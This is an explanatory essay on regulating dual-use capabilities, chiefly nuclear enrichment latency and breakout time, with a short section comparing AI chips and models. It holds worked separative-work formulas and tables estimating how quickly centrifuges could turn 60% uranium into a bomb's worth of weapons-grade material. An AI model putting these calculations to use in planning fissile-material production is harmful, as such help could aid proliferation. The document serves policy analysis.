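# Governing dual-use capabilities whose possession signals no declared intent

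## What is a capability without a declared intent?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, above the roughly 0.7% found in nature. Urenco USA is licensed to enrich uranium in Eunice, New Mexico, where its plant opened in 2010, according to the NRC, the United States' nuclear regulator. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* explains that enrichment plants make reactor fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. A bomb needs a much higher share, commonly above 90% according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the same technology can produce it. A country that can enrich uranium at all faces no technical barrier to reaching weapons levels, "only legal prohibitions", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101*.

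The layout of an enrichment plant gives some evidence of whether it is making reactor fuel or weapons uranium. Centrifuges work in linked rows called cascades, and Popular Science's *Instant Expert* describes the cascades for fuel as shorter than those for weapons uranium. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body, goes further in *Uranium Enrichment*, which describes weapons uranium as coming from "specially designed" plants. But an operator can reconnect the same centrifuges, so the layout is evidence of what a plant is making now but only weak evidence of what it will make next year. A high enrichment level doesn't settle whether the uranium is for weapons either, since some research reactors use uranium enriched to 90% to make medical isotopes.

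An outsider who inspects such a plant learns what its owner could do, but much less about what the owner intends. Stocks of industrial chemicals, biology laboratories, large AI models and the data centres that run them pose the same difficulty. People hold them for ordinary reasons, but a few holders could use them to cause serious harm, and a government that waits for proof of a hostile purpose may get it too late. Governments have dealt with this piecemeal, through arms control treaties, inspections, export controls, oversight of research and, most recently, rules for AI developers.

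### Latency, hedging and conversion time

A technology is dual-use if it has both an accepted peaceful use and a use that could cause serious harm. The label alone excludes few technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects arms control, Vaynman and Volpe observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications to some degree.

Latency is more specific and refers to being able to build a weapon, or another dangerous capability, without having built it. Japan is the usual nuclear example. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, judge that Japan has had many of the necessary technical capabilities since the 1970s and could probably build weapons within months, though they find little public evidence of active plans to do so. Hedging is deliberate latency, in which a state keeps the capability to preserve the option to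 build.

Specialists define "latency" and "threshold" differently. Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capabilities that accumulate unintentionally, as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, and they call a state a "threshold" state once it could have a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), the political scientist Scott Sagan treats latency as the time a government would need to develop a weapon from its current position if it chose to. The broad sense, which leaves out motive, is more useful to a regulator because whether the holder meant to create an option is usually what is in dispute.

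Sagan's question is about conversion time, which in any field is the time needed to turn things held for other purposes into the dangerous capability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, uses the term more narrowly for the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. Its estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else.

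Breakout time, the nuclear form of conversion time, is how long a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It does not include the time needed to build the weapon, though newspapers often report it as if it did. The Arms Control Association estimates that Iran, before the June 2025 attacks on its nuclear sites, could have produced enough material for several bombs within a week but would likely have needed up to six months to build the warheads.

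### Parts, whole and decision

In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared his country's position to that of someone building a car. In a television interview quoted by Levite and Dalton, he said that a car needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox, and that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, though "each one serves its own purpose". The comparison is useful because it separates three things that people tend to merge in public argument: having the components, having the assembled capability, and having decided to use it.

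Sagan shows how easily a claim about know-how turns into a claim about the ability to build a bomb. In September 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to produce nuclear weapons, and that *if* they also had the fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes), the world was relying on their good intentions. Within a year Greenpeace was citing him for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb in several months. This version left out the condition that they have fissile material, which is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain.

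Scholars made a similar mistake with a more elaborate method. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published an index of nuclear capability that counted such things as nitric acid production, electricity supply and car factories, but did not treat enriched uranium or plutonium as necessary. A list of components is informative only if it includes the one that is hard to get. As Sagan points out, the index ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before North Korea tested a bomb.

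It is also unclear when a set of parts counts as a weapon. In the early 1990s, Pakistan purportedly began to manufacture nuclear weapons while keeping the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles separate, a condition known as being "a screwdriver's turn away". Levite and Dalton regard a state in that position as already past the threshold, since it needs only hours or days to finish. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them but does not define manufacturing.

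A decision is harder still to observe, and it can come long after the hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) records that Iran's expansion of enrichment after 2019 shortened its breakout time. It also cites a public American intelligence assessment from 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Sometimes a government has made no decision at all. Sagan takes up the historian Itty Abraham's point that some governments are undecided or deeply divided about what their nuclear programme is for, a condition he calls "nuclear ambivalence" to distinguish it from the ambiguity that outsiders face. A decision to build a weapon is also separate from a decision to use it.

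### The regulator's dilemma

A regulator, such as an inspectorate, an export-licensing office or a worried neighbouring government, may know that someone has a capability but know nothing certain about its purpose. It can act on the capability alone, by banning, rationing or removing it. Most of the burden then falls on holders who had no harmful purpose, and they are likely to resist. Sagan writes that many states without nuclear weapons fear that international control of fuel production would cut into the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy that Article IV of the NPT guarantees them. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a net for clearing orbital debris, which closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. A ban broad enough to cover the weapon would also cover the cleaning equipment.

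The alternative is to wait for evidence of intent. This works only under a condition that one can write down:

time to detect and confirm + time to respond < conversion time

If conversion takes twelve weeks and inspectors need four to find and confirm the first illicit step, governments have eight weeks to respond. If conversion takes one week, a monthly inspection may find the violation only after it is complete. Waiting is therefore reasonable in the first case, but in the second it could leave governments almost no time to act, even if the holder and the evidence of its motives are the same.

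Better intelligence about motives would not remove the difficulty, because even a correct finding can go out of date. In 2004, ElBaradei worried that good intentions rest on a country's sense of security and "could therefore be subject to rapid change". A plant stands for decades, and its owner can quickly change its purpose at any point in that time.

States knowingly left this gap open in the nuclear field. In a 1977 study that Sagan discusses, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues warned of governments "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it". Levite and Dalton argue that the NPT's negotiators knew about the gap. Governments would renounce weapons only if they could keep an option for extreme circumstances, which meant the right to withdraw on ninety days' notice and redirect facilities and material they had accumulated lawfully. On this account, a treaty that closed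 the gap would have had fewer members.

The IAEA copes with the dilemma by leaving intent out. Its mapping of the routes by which a state could acquire bomb material "does not involve judgements about a State's intention" to take any of them. Its older inspection rules also assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Every state under full safeguards (the agency's declarations, accounting and inspections) is therefore treated as a possible violator in this technical sense, without being accused of anything. That is tolerable because an inspection burdens an innocent holder much less than a prohibition would. Inspections provide warning, and the value of a warning depends on the inequality above.

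### Merchant ships in 1922

The problem is older than nuclear energy. On 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race in battleship building. It capped the total replacement tonnage of each navy's capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The limits did not cover merchant ships, and could not have if trade was to continue. But merchant ships can carry guns, so a power with a large merchant fleet had something like a latent second navy.

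Article XIV of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, official text, 1924) barred all preparations in merchant ships "in time of peace" for installing armaments to convert the ships into warships. It made one exception, for "the necessary stiffening of decks" to mount guns of up to six inches in calibre.

Several features of this clause recur in later regimes. The signatories did not limit how many liners and freighters a country could own. They regulated the steps that shorten conversion, and only in peacetime, when such steps would create a hidden advantage. They also accepted that some preparation would happen anyway, and limited what it could yield by allowing decks to be stiffened only for guns of up to six inches. The treaty allowed sixteen-inch guns on capital ships and eight-inch guns on new warships of other classes, so a converted liner might raid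 commerce but would be a poor match for a battleship. But because stiffened decks were now lawful, finding one revealed nothing about what the owner planned.

Ships were also a comparatively easy case. Vaynman and Volpe note that disguising a metal warship as a merchant vessel took substantial modifications that degraded its performance. The signatories could therefore count on the two kinds of ship looking different, but no one can count on a flask of bacteria meant for a weapon looking different from one meant for peaceful use.

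### What a rule can attach to

A rule about a dangerous capability has to regulate the object, the purpose, the conduct or the holder. The Washington treaty has examples of the first three. Article V regulated an object by forbidding any party to acquire a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, whatever it wanted the ship for. Article XIV regulated purpose, since work that would otherwise be ordinary maintenance on a merchant ship was a violation if it prepared the ship for war. Article XVIII regulated conduct by forbidding the parties to sell or give away a warship that might then join a foreign navy. The NPT regulates by holder, forbidding most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and committing the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursuing disarmament.

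Object rules are the easiest to enforce because most disputes can be settled by measurement. They work well where harmful versions are visibly different from harmless ones. Otherwise they restrict too much or too little. No treaty bans uranium enriched to 20% uranium-235 or more, which the IAEA classes as highly enriched, and Levite and Dalton see no consensus for such a ban. The 20% threshold seems a natural place for one, since they see few legitimate peaceful uses above it.

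Rules based on purpose come closest to addressing what people fear, but they require an enforcer to prove a state of mind. The chemical and biological weapons treaties make this easier with a general-purpose criterion, which bans any item of a class unless its holder keeps it for permitted purposes, in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. Rules on conduct give the enforcer an event to look for, such as a sale, a test or a refitting, but that event may come late. Rules based on the holder avoid much case-by-case judgement, but they assume that a holder trusted today will still be trustworthy after a change of government, and they cause resentment among those they exclude.

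### AI models, training, inference and chips

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of them process text as short pieces called tokens. A single model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry.

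Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token in a text, and a computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and graded attempts at tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all of this takes. A common rule of thumb for the simplest designs is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

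Inference is running the finished model. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes roughly one thirty-billionth of the compute used in the training run. The total becomes large when a company serves millions of users or runs thousands of copies on a long task. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, and train it further, on far less hardware than its developer needed to create it.

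AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and developers link thousands of them in data centres. The same chips can be used for training, inference and often scientific computing, so possessing a hall full of them is about as ambiguous as possessing a hall full of centrifuges.

In Salehi's terms, the chips, data and engineers are the car parts, and the trained model is something like the car. The analogy fails in one way that matters for regulation, because the operator of an enrichment plant sets the enrichment level and can measure it, while an AI developer does not specify most of a model's abilities in advance and has to find them by testing. This testing, known as elicitation, uses prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most the model can do. Some developers and regulators have set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured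 or suspected ability at which extra safeguards are required. A developer whose elicitation was weak may have a model above such a threshold without knowing it.

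## What does possession reveal about intent?

Most states that have been able to make the material for a nuclear bomb have never built one. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 states that developed this capacity between 1939 and 2012, through plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used reactor fuel to separate its plutonium. Ten of them, about a third, went on to acquire weapons. That share is high enough to warrant concern, but far too low to justify treating every state with the capacity as a bomb-maker.

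The ratio also combines countries with different histories. The United States built its first plants to make bombs, so the intention came before the capability. The Netherlands built its plants to make reactor fuel and has used them only for that.

### Counting the holders

Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset records individual plants rather than countries. They began with the 69 countries that had operated at least one research reactor, assuming that a country without one was very unlikely to build anything more sensitive. For each country, they searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources. They included a plant only if they had at least two independent sources for it, and ruled a country out only when five or more sources indicated that it had never pursued such plants. A plant counted once construction had started, and two enrichment technologies on one site counted as two plants.

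The two researchers coded a plant as military if sources tied it to a weapons programme, if it made or was meant to make bomb material, or if the armed forces helped to build or run it. By that test, 22 of the 31 states built at least one military plant. Japan is not among the 22, although they allow that it may have been hedging. The coding identifies documented programmes, so a state that hedges without starting one is coded as civilian.

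Later counts of latent states are slightly higher than the original 31. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts 32, and *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) counts 33, with about 250 sites. The list of plants also grew, from 241 in the original article to 253 in version 1.2 of the data, published as *nl 1.2 df*. Six of the original 31 states had built only one plant, so researchers can add or remove a country by discovering or reclassifying a single laboratory. That probably explains most of the difference, since all of these counts rest on the same two technologies. Counts of armed states also vary. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark 2022) gives thirteen, probably because it includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union collapsed.

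A larger uncertainty is what should count as intent. Of the 32 states that Whitlark and Mehta count as holders, only Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain never had a weapons programme. Seventeen had one without acquiring weapons, and the other ten, fewer than a third, acquired them. So about 84% of holders had a weapons programme at some time. The share seeking weapons in any given year must be lower, because programmes start and stop. Taiwan, for example, has moved back and forth between energy and weapons.

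Even the label "energy only" is imprecise. In 1973 the Spanish government gave Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a study indicating that Spain could build a nuclear weapon quickly. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) interprets this as pressure on Washington to do more for Spain's defence.

### Weak signs and strong signs

To judge whether a particular holder is seeking weapons, an analyst can start from a base rate and adjust it for each sign that turns up. By Bayes' rule, the size of the adjustment depends on how much more common the sign is among weapon seekers than among peaceful holders.

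In a hypothetical group of 1,000 holders, 100 (10%) are seeking weapons. A sign that appears in 90% of seekers and 60% of peaceful holders would turn up in 90 seekers and 540 peaceful holders, so the probability that a holder with the sign is a seeker is 90/630, or about 14%. The sign raises the estimate by only about four percentage points, though an analyst who knew only that 90% of seekers show it might think it damning. A different sign that appears in 50% of seekers and 1% of peaceful holders would turn up in 50 seekers and 9 peaceful holders. It would raise the probability to 50/59, or about 85%, even though half of the seekers never show it.

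The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the sign = odds before it × (share of seekers with the sign ÷ share of peaceful holders with it)

The odds start at 1 to 9. The weak sign multiplies them by 1.5 and the strong one by 50. About ten weak signs would equal one strong sign, but only if they were independent, and they often aren't. A large plant also has a large staff, large equipment orders and many guards, so an analyst can easily count the plant's size as four separate signs.

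The prior matters most when the evidence is weak. With a prior of one in three instead of 10%, the weak sign raises the probability to 43% and the strong one raises it to 96%.

Not finding a sign is also evidence, though often weak evidence. If an inspector looks for the strong sign and doesn't find it, the holder is one of 50 seekers or 891 peaceful holders, and the probability that the holder is a seeker falls from 10% to about 5%. If seekers learn to hide the sign so well that only 5% of them show it, the probability falls only to 9.6%.

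Nobody has measured these percentages for real indicators, but the indicators can be ranked roughly. Scale beyond civilian need is fairly weak evidence of intent to build weapons. A plant that makes far more fuel than its owner's reactors and customers can use needs explaining, but the owner may plan more reactors or hope to export. Small scale isn't reassuring either, since Israel and North Korea made enough material for bombs without commercial-size plants.

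Secrecy is stronger evidence of military intent than possession alone. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 21 of the 31 states built at least one plant in secret, and the researchers judge that all 21 arguably had dedicated weapons programmes. Purely civilian plants tended to be in the open from the start. The data may overstate this association, because researchers can code only the secret plants that were later discovered, and concealment is one reason observers call a programme military. A holder that fears attack also has a reason to hide its equipment, whatever the equipment is for.

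Weapon-specific work comes closest to the 50-and-1 case. Preparing a nuclear test site has no plausible civilian purpose, and neither does some work on explosives. But a hedger can put this work off until it has openly mastered enrichment or reprocessing, which is the harder step. Until then, inspectors will find much the same things at its plants as at a peaceful holder's.

### Deterrence without a weapon

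Dividing holders into seekers and peaceful users leaves out those whose intention is conditional. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, said that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann opens his theory chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, with this episode. He defines latent nuclear deterrence as the use of latency to influence other states, and distinguishes three mechanisms.

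In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to acquire the weapon but not necessarily to use it. The threat works only because other governments dislike the spread of nuclear weapons. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared in 1961 that Egypt would secure atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to assemble a bomb after a war begins and use it in that war. Deterrence by doubt relies on an adversary being unable to rule out that the bomb already exists. In the early 1990s the CIA put the chance that North Korea had one or two weapons at 50-50, and Fuhrmann thinks this may have influenced some American officials when they considered military action in 1994.

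The theory also faces three obstacles. First, an attacker may expect to win the war or destroy the plants before any bomb is ready, and leaders tend to give less weight to consequences that will come after they have left office. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, faster than a state without a bomb could be confident of assembling one. Second, a state that builds a bomb risks sanctions and broken alliances, so its threat to build one over a small matter is hard to believe. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody had reason to expect Japan to build a bomb in response. Third, the threat may provoke the attack or arms race it was supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's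 nuclear plants to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann's remedies are a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that adversaries know about, high stakes, and restraint. The plant shortens the time needed to build a bomb, and a programme with many scattered sites is harder to destroy. The plant also draws other governments' attention to the possibility of a bomb. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could probably have built one in about the same time, but only Argentina had an active programme for making bomb material and worried its neighbours. High stakes make it believable that a state would accept the consequences of arming.

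Restraint means convincing others that the state will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. Deterrence by proliferation depends on this, because a rival that expects the state to build a bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back. But restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, because convincing others of the state's peaceful intentions also convinces them that it has no bomb.

Scholars disagree about how close a state should come to having a nuclear weapon. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds that threatening to build nuclear weapons wins the most concessions from the United States when a state has a moderate amount of latency. A state that could finish a bomb immediately struggles to convince others that it will stop. Fuhrmann argues that being closer to a weapon improves deterrence, provided that the state can still reassure others.

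Outside observers may be unable to tell a hedger who follows Fuhrmann's advice from a peaceful holder, because both will show off their plants, join the NPT and do no weapons work. The only evidence of the difference may be in private papers. For example, Fuhrmann quotes a secret 1978 document in which Brazil's National Security Council credited latency with increasing the country's "political, economic bargaining power".

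### Does latency protect its holders?

If nuclear latency deters attack or wins concessions, states have a reason to acquire it even if they don't want a bomb, so possession is weaker evidence that they want one. Statistical studies of whether latency has these effects have produced conflicting results.

Fuhrmann and Tkach found fewer military disputes directed at latent states, a result they call preliminary. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded almost the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Mattiacci and colleagues found that cooperation depended on whether the holder had been open about its plants.

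| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Regression on pairs of states, year by year, 1945–2000 | A latent state is nearly 40% less likely to become the target of a militarised dispute |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Regressions on several military and bargaining outcomes | No significant protection from violent disputes; more American sanctions |
| Mattiacci and colleagues | Event data on American overtures to latent states | More overtures to states with open laboratory-scale plants; the reverse for secret laboratory or pilot plants |
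| Fuhrmann | Pairs of rivals before and after one becomes latent, 1946–2010, with matching | UN voting 8–12% closer if the programme is restrained, 10–32% further apart if it is not |

The studies appear to disagree partly because they measure different things. A militarised dispute can be a threat or a show of force without violence, so a state may face fewer nonviolent disputes but just as many violent ones. It may also face more sanctions because its adversaries prefer economic pressure to an attack.

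The studies also group holders differently. Fuhrmann and Tkach treated any unarmed state with one working plant as latent, whether the plant was a small laboratory or a commercial factory. If latency protects some holders and endangers others, a study that pools them can find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on the mix. When Mattiacci and her colleagues separate open plants from secret ones, the sign of the relationship changes, which suggests that pooling is part of the problem.

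Whitlark and Mehta find that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity drive states to acquire latency, and that energy needs generally don't. A state with an enduring rival will have more disputes than most whether or not it has an enrichment plant, which could hide a deterrent effect. A rich state with a powerful ally may have fewer, which could make latency seem to deter disputes when it doesn't. A regression can adjust for these differences only as far as its variables capture them. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's results, latent states at first seemed 77% more likely to start disputes, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for active weapons programmes.

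Fuhrmann's later design is the strongest of the four on this point, because it follows the same pairs of rivals before and after one of them becomes latent. But voting similarly at the United Nations is very different from being safe. A thaw between two rivals could also make one of them more restrained and bring their votes closer together, even if latency had little effect.

Fuhrmann explains the mixed findings by arguing that latency helps restrained holders and harms the others. This fits the evidence better than a flat yes or no, but it is less useful to a government deciding what to do about a neighbour's plant. Fuhrmann classes a programme as unrestrained when the leadership has decided to build a bomb, has made the project a high priority with broad domestic support, and does not intend to reverse course. Historians can often establish these things from archives, but the government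 making the decision still does not know them.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Outsiders misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme twice, first underestimating it and later overestimating it. During the 1980s Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly inspected its declared nuclear material and found no diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large undeclared programme, including equipment for separating uranium isotopes with magnets, a method from the Second World War that most specialists thought obsolete. The earlier inspections had been accurate about the declared material, but they were weak evidence about Iraq as a whole, because a state seeking weapons had strong reason to keep incriminating work away from the material being inspected.

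Declared material did not guarantee safety either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to make a crude bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Iraq hoped to have its first weapon by April 1991. The programme failed, and the American-led coalition freed Kuwait at the end of February. Before the ground war, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, had worried that Iraq might already have a bomb. It did not, but deterrence by doubt relies on this kind of uncertainty.

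The second error came in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of the main pieces of nuclear evidence was Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy considered artillery rockets the likelier use, and the tubes did turn out to be for rockets. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

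The agencies had reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had sought a bomb before, had deceived inspectors for years, and had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population. This history justified a high prior, and the surprise of 1991 pushed it higher. But a high prior makes weak evidence look conclusive, and it led analysts to read missing evidence as proof of successful concealment, so a clean inspection could no longer lower their estimate.

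Iraq's own conduct made the error easier to make. It had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991, partly in secret and without adequate records, so it could not prove that they were gone. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam had wanted to keep Iran, the enemy he feared most, unsure whether Iraq still had such weapons. Secrecy is usually one of the better signs of a weapons programme, but some of Iraq's secrecy in 2003 hid the fact that it no longer had the weapons.

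## How long would conversion take?

A holder's purpose is hard to establish, as the two misjudgements of Iraq showed, so governments often ask instead how quickly it could build the weapon if it decided to. Nuclear specialists have worked on this question longer than anyone else, and breakout time is the best-developed measure they have. It depends on the amount of material a bomb needs, the work needed to enrich that material, and the rate at which the state's centrifuges can do the work:

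breakout time = (material for one bomb × work per kilogram) ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per day)

The physics is simple and undisputed. Published answers differ because people use different numbers and because some are answering a different question.

### How much material a bomb needs

Most estimates start from the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". It is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing and differ from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction.

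The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, twice the 4 kg that the US Department of Energy uses. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that if the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget would hardly allow. The IAEA's figure is therefore partly an administrative choice, and Moore sets out to correct the common mistake of reading it as the minimum for a bomb.

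Some critics think the IAEA's "significant quantity", the amount of nuclear material it uses as the threshold for a possible bomb, is far too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) cites estimates that a 20-kiloton bomb takes about 16 kg of highly enriched uranium with little technical skill and 5 kg with a lot. Enrichment work is proportional to the amount of uranium produced, so a design that needs half as much uranium halves the breakout time.

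The usual target of 90% enrichment is a convention too. The physicist Holdren writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a bomb designed for 93% uranium would still explode with the same mass of 60% uranium, at about a quarter of the yield. About four times the mass would restore the full yield, but the bomb would be too heavy for a missile. If a state already has enough 60% uranium and would accept such a weapon, it needs no further enrichment.

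### Separative work

An enrichment plant sorts a feed of uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, with less. Separative work measures how much sorting this takes, in separative work units (SWU). It depends only on the masses and concentrations involved, whatever machine does the sorting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

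work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are their fractions of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t) and T = F − P.

One significant quantity at 90% is 27.8 kg of uranium. If the plant starts from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the tails, each kilogram of product needs 218.2 kg of feed, leaves 217.2 kg of tails, and requires 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU. Producing the full 27.8 kg takes about 5,360 SWU and 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

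If the plant instead starts from uranium at 60% and leaves 20% in the tails, each kilogram of product needs only 1.75 kg of feed. The work per kilogram is 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081), or about 2.24 SWU. The whole quantity takes about 62 SWU, roughly 1/86 of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

Part of the difference comes from the tails. The second plant discards uranium that is still 20% uranium-235. Stripping the tails down to 0.3% would reduce the feed needed from 49 kg to 42 kg, but would double the work to about 126 SWU. A state in a hurry with feed to spare would choose the higher tails. Cochran gives a similar example in which the feed is reactor fuel enriched to 4%. Raising the tails from 0.25% to 2% roughly halves the work and nearly doubles the fuel required.

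Holding the tails at 0.3% throughout gives a fairer picture of where the work falls:

| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at that level for one significant quantity | Work already done (SWU) | Work remaining (SWU) | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0 | 5,360 | 0% |
| 5% | 530 kg | 3,820 | 1,540 | 71% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 4,850 | 510 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,230 | 130 | 98% |
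| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 | 0 | 100% |

Holdren gets nearly the same shares for a 93% product, with 71% of the work done at 5% and 97% at 60%.

Enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment there are 19, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one. Most of the uranium-238 is gone by the time the uranium is fit for an ordinary power reactor, so each later stage has much less material to process.

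This makes an enrichment programme more ambiguous than it appears from the percentages. Uranium enriched to 5% looks nothing like weapons material, and any country that makes its own reactor fuel will have a lot of it. By Holdren's figures, a large reactor uses about 20,000 kg a year, which is enough feed for nearly 38 significant quantities, with 71% of the enrichment work on each already done.

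### From work to days

Centrifuges vary a great deal in output. Holdren puts Iran's oldest model at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year and its newest at 6 to 10, while a typical modern commercial machine in Europe or the United States manages about 50. A plant with 1,000 machines of 5 SWU each does 5,000 SWU a year, or 13.7 a day. It would need 391 days to make one significant quantity from natural uranium, and four and a half days from 60% uranium. (Dividing an AI model's training compute by the speed of a hall of chips gives the length of a training run in the same way.)

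| Centrifuges and yearly output of each | From natural uranium, 0.3% tails | From 60% uranium, 20% tails |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at 5 SWU | 5.4 years | 23 days |
| 1,000 at 1 SWU | 5.4 years | 23 days |
| 1,000 at 5 SWU | 391 days | 4.5 days |
| 1,000 at 10 SWU | 196 days | 2.3 days |
| 5,000 at 5 SWU | 78 days | 22 hours |

Doubling the number of machines or the output of each halves the time. For a state starting from natural uranium, that can save months or years. A state with a stock of 60% uranium could lose nine-tenths of its capacity, going from the fourth row to the first, and still finish in just over three weeks. Outsiders estimating how much time they have should therefore worry about the stock before the machines.

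Even with a good count of machines, estimates of conversion time depend on whether idle machines are included. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, calculated that in February 2025 Iran had about 58,800 SWU a year of installed capacity, but that the machines enriching uranium provided 43,800. Starting from natural uranium, producing a significant quantity would take 33 days at the first capacity and 45 days at the second.

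Conversion time depends as much on the type of centrifuge as on the number. Holdren estimates that if 1% of Iran's centrifuges survived the attacks of 2025 and 2026, they could do 1,000 to 2,000 SWU a year. Even at the lower rate, they could turn a quarter of the earlier stock of 60% enriched uranium into material for three bombs in four and a half months. But 1% is only about 200 machines, so they would have to average about 5 SWU a year each to reach that rate. If they were all of the oldest type, the same job would take about two years.

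The formula underestimates conversion time when the calculated time is very short. Iran's total enrichment capacity in early 2025 could in theory have done 62 SWU in about half a day. Albright and colleagues estimated that Fordow, Iran's underground plant, would produce its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in less than a week. Fordow had only some of the centrifuges, and its operators would also have had to change the connections between cascades, feed in the gas and collect the product. These tasks set a minimum of perhaps a few days, however many centrifuges there are.

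### What the figure leaves out

Breakout time ends with enriched uranium in gas form. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) lists the remaining steps: turning the gas into powder, making the metal core, assembling it with the other components, and fitting the weapon to a delivery system. Holdren reports respectable estimates of a month to a year for fabricating the weapon. Making it small enough for a missile would take longer, and a state that skipped a nuclear test would be relying on an unproven design.

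Adding this time to the breakout time can overstate the total, because a state can do much of the weapon work before or during enrichment. The Congressional Research Service notes that American intelligence agencies made this assumption about Iran in 2015, when they estimated a year for the material and a year for the weapon, but only about one year in total. A state that had already secretly finished all the other work would need little more than the breakout time plus the time to make the core.

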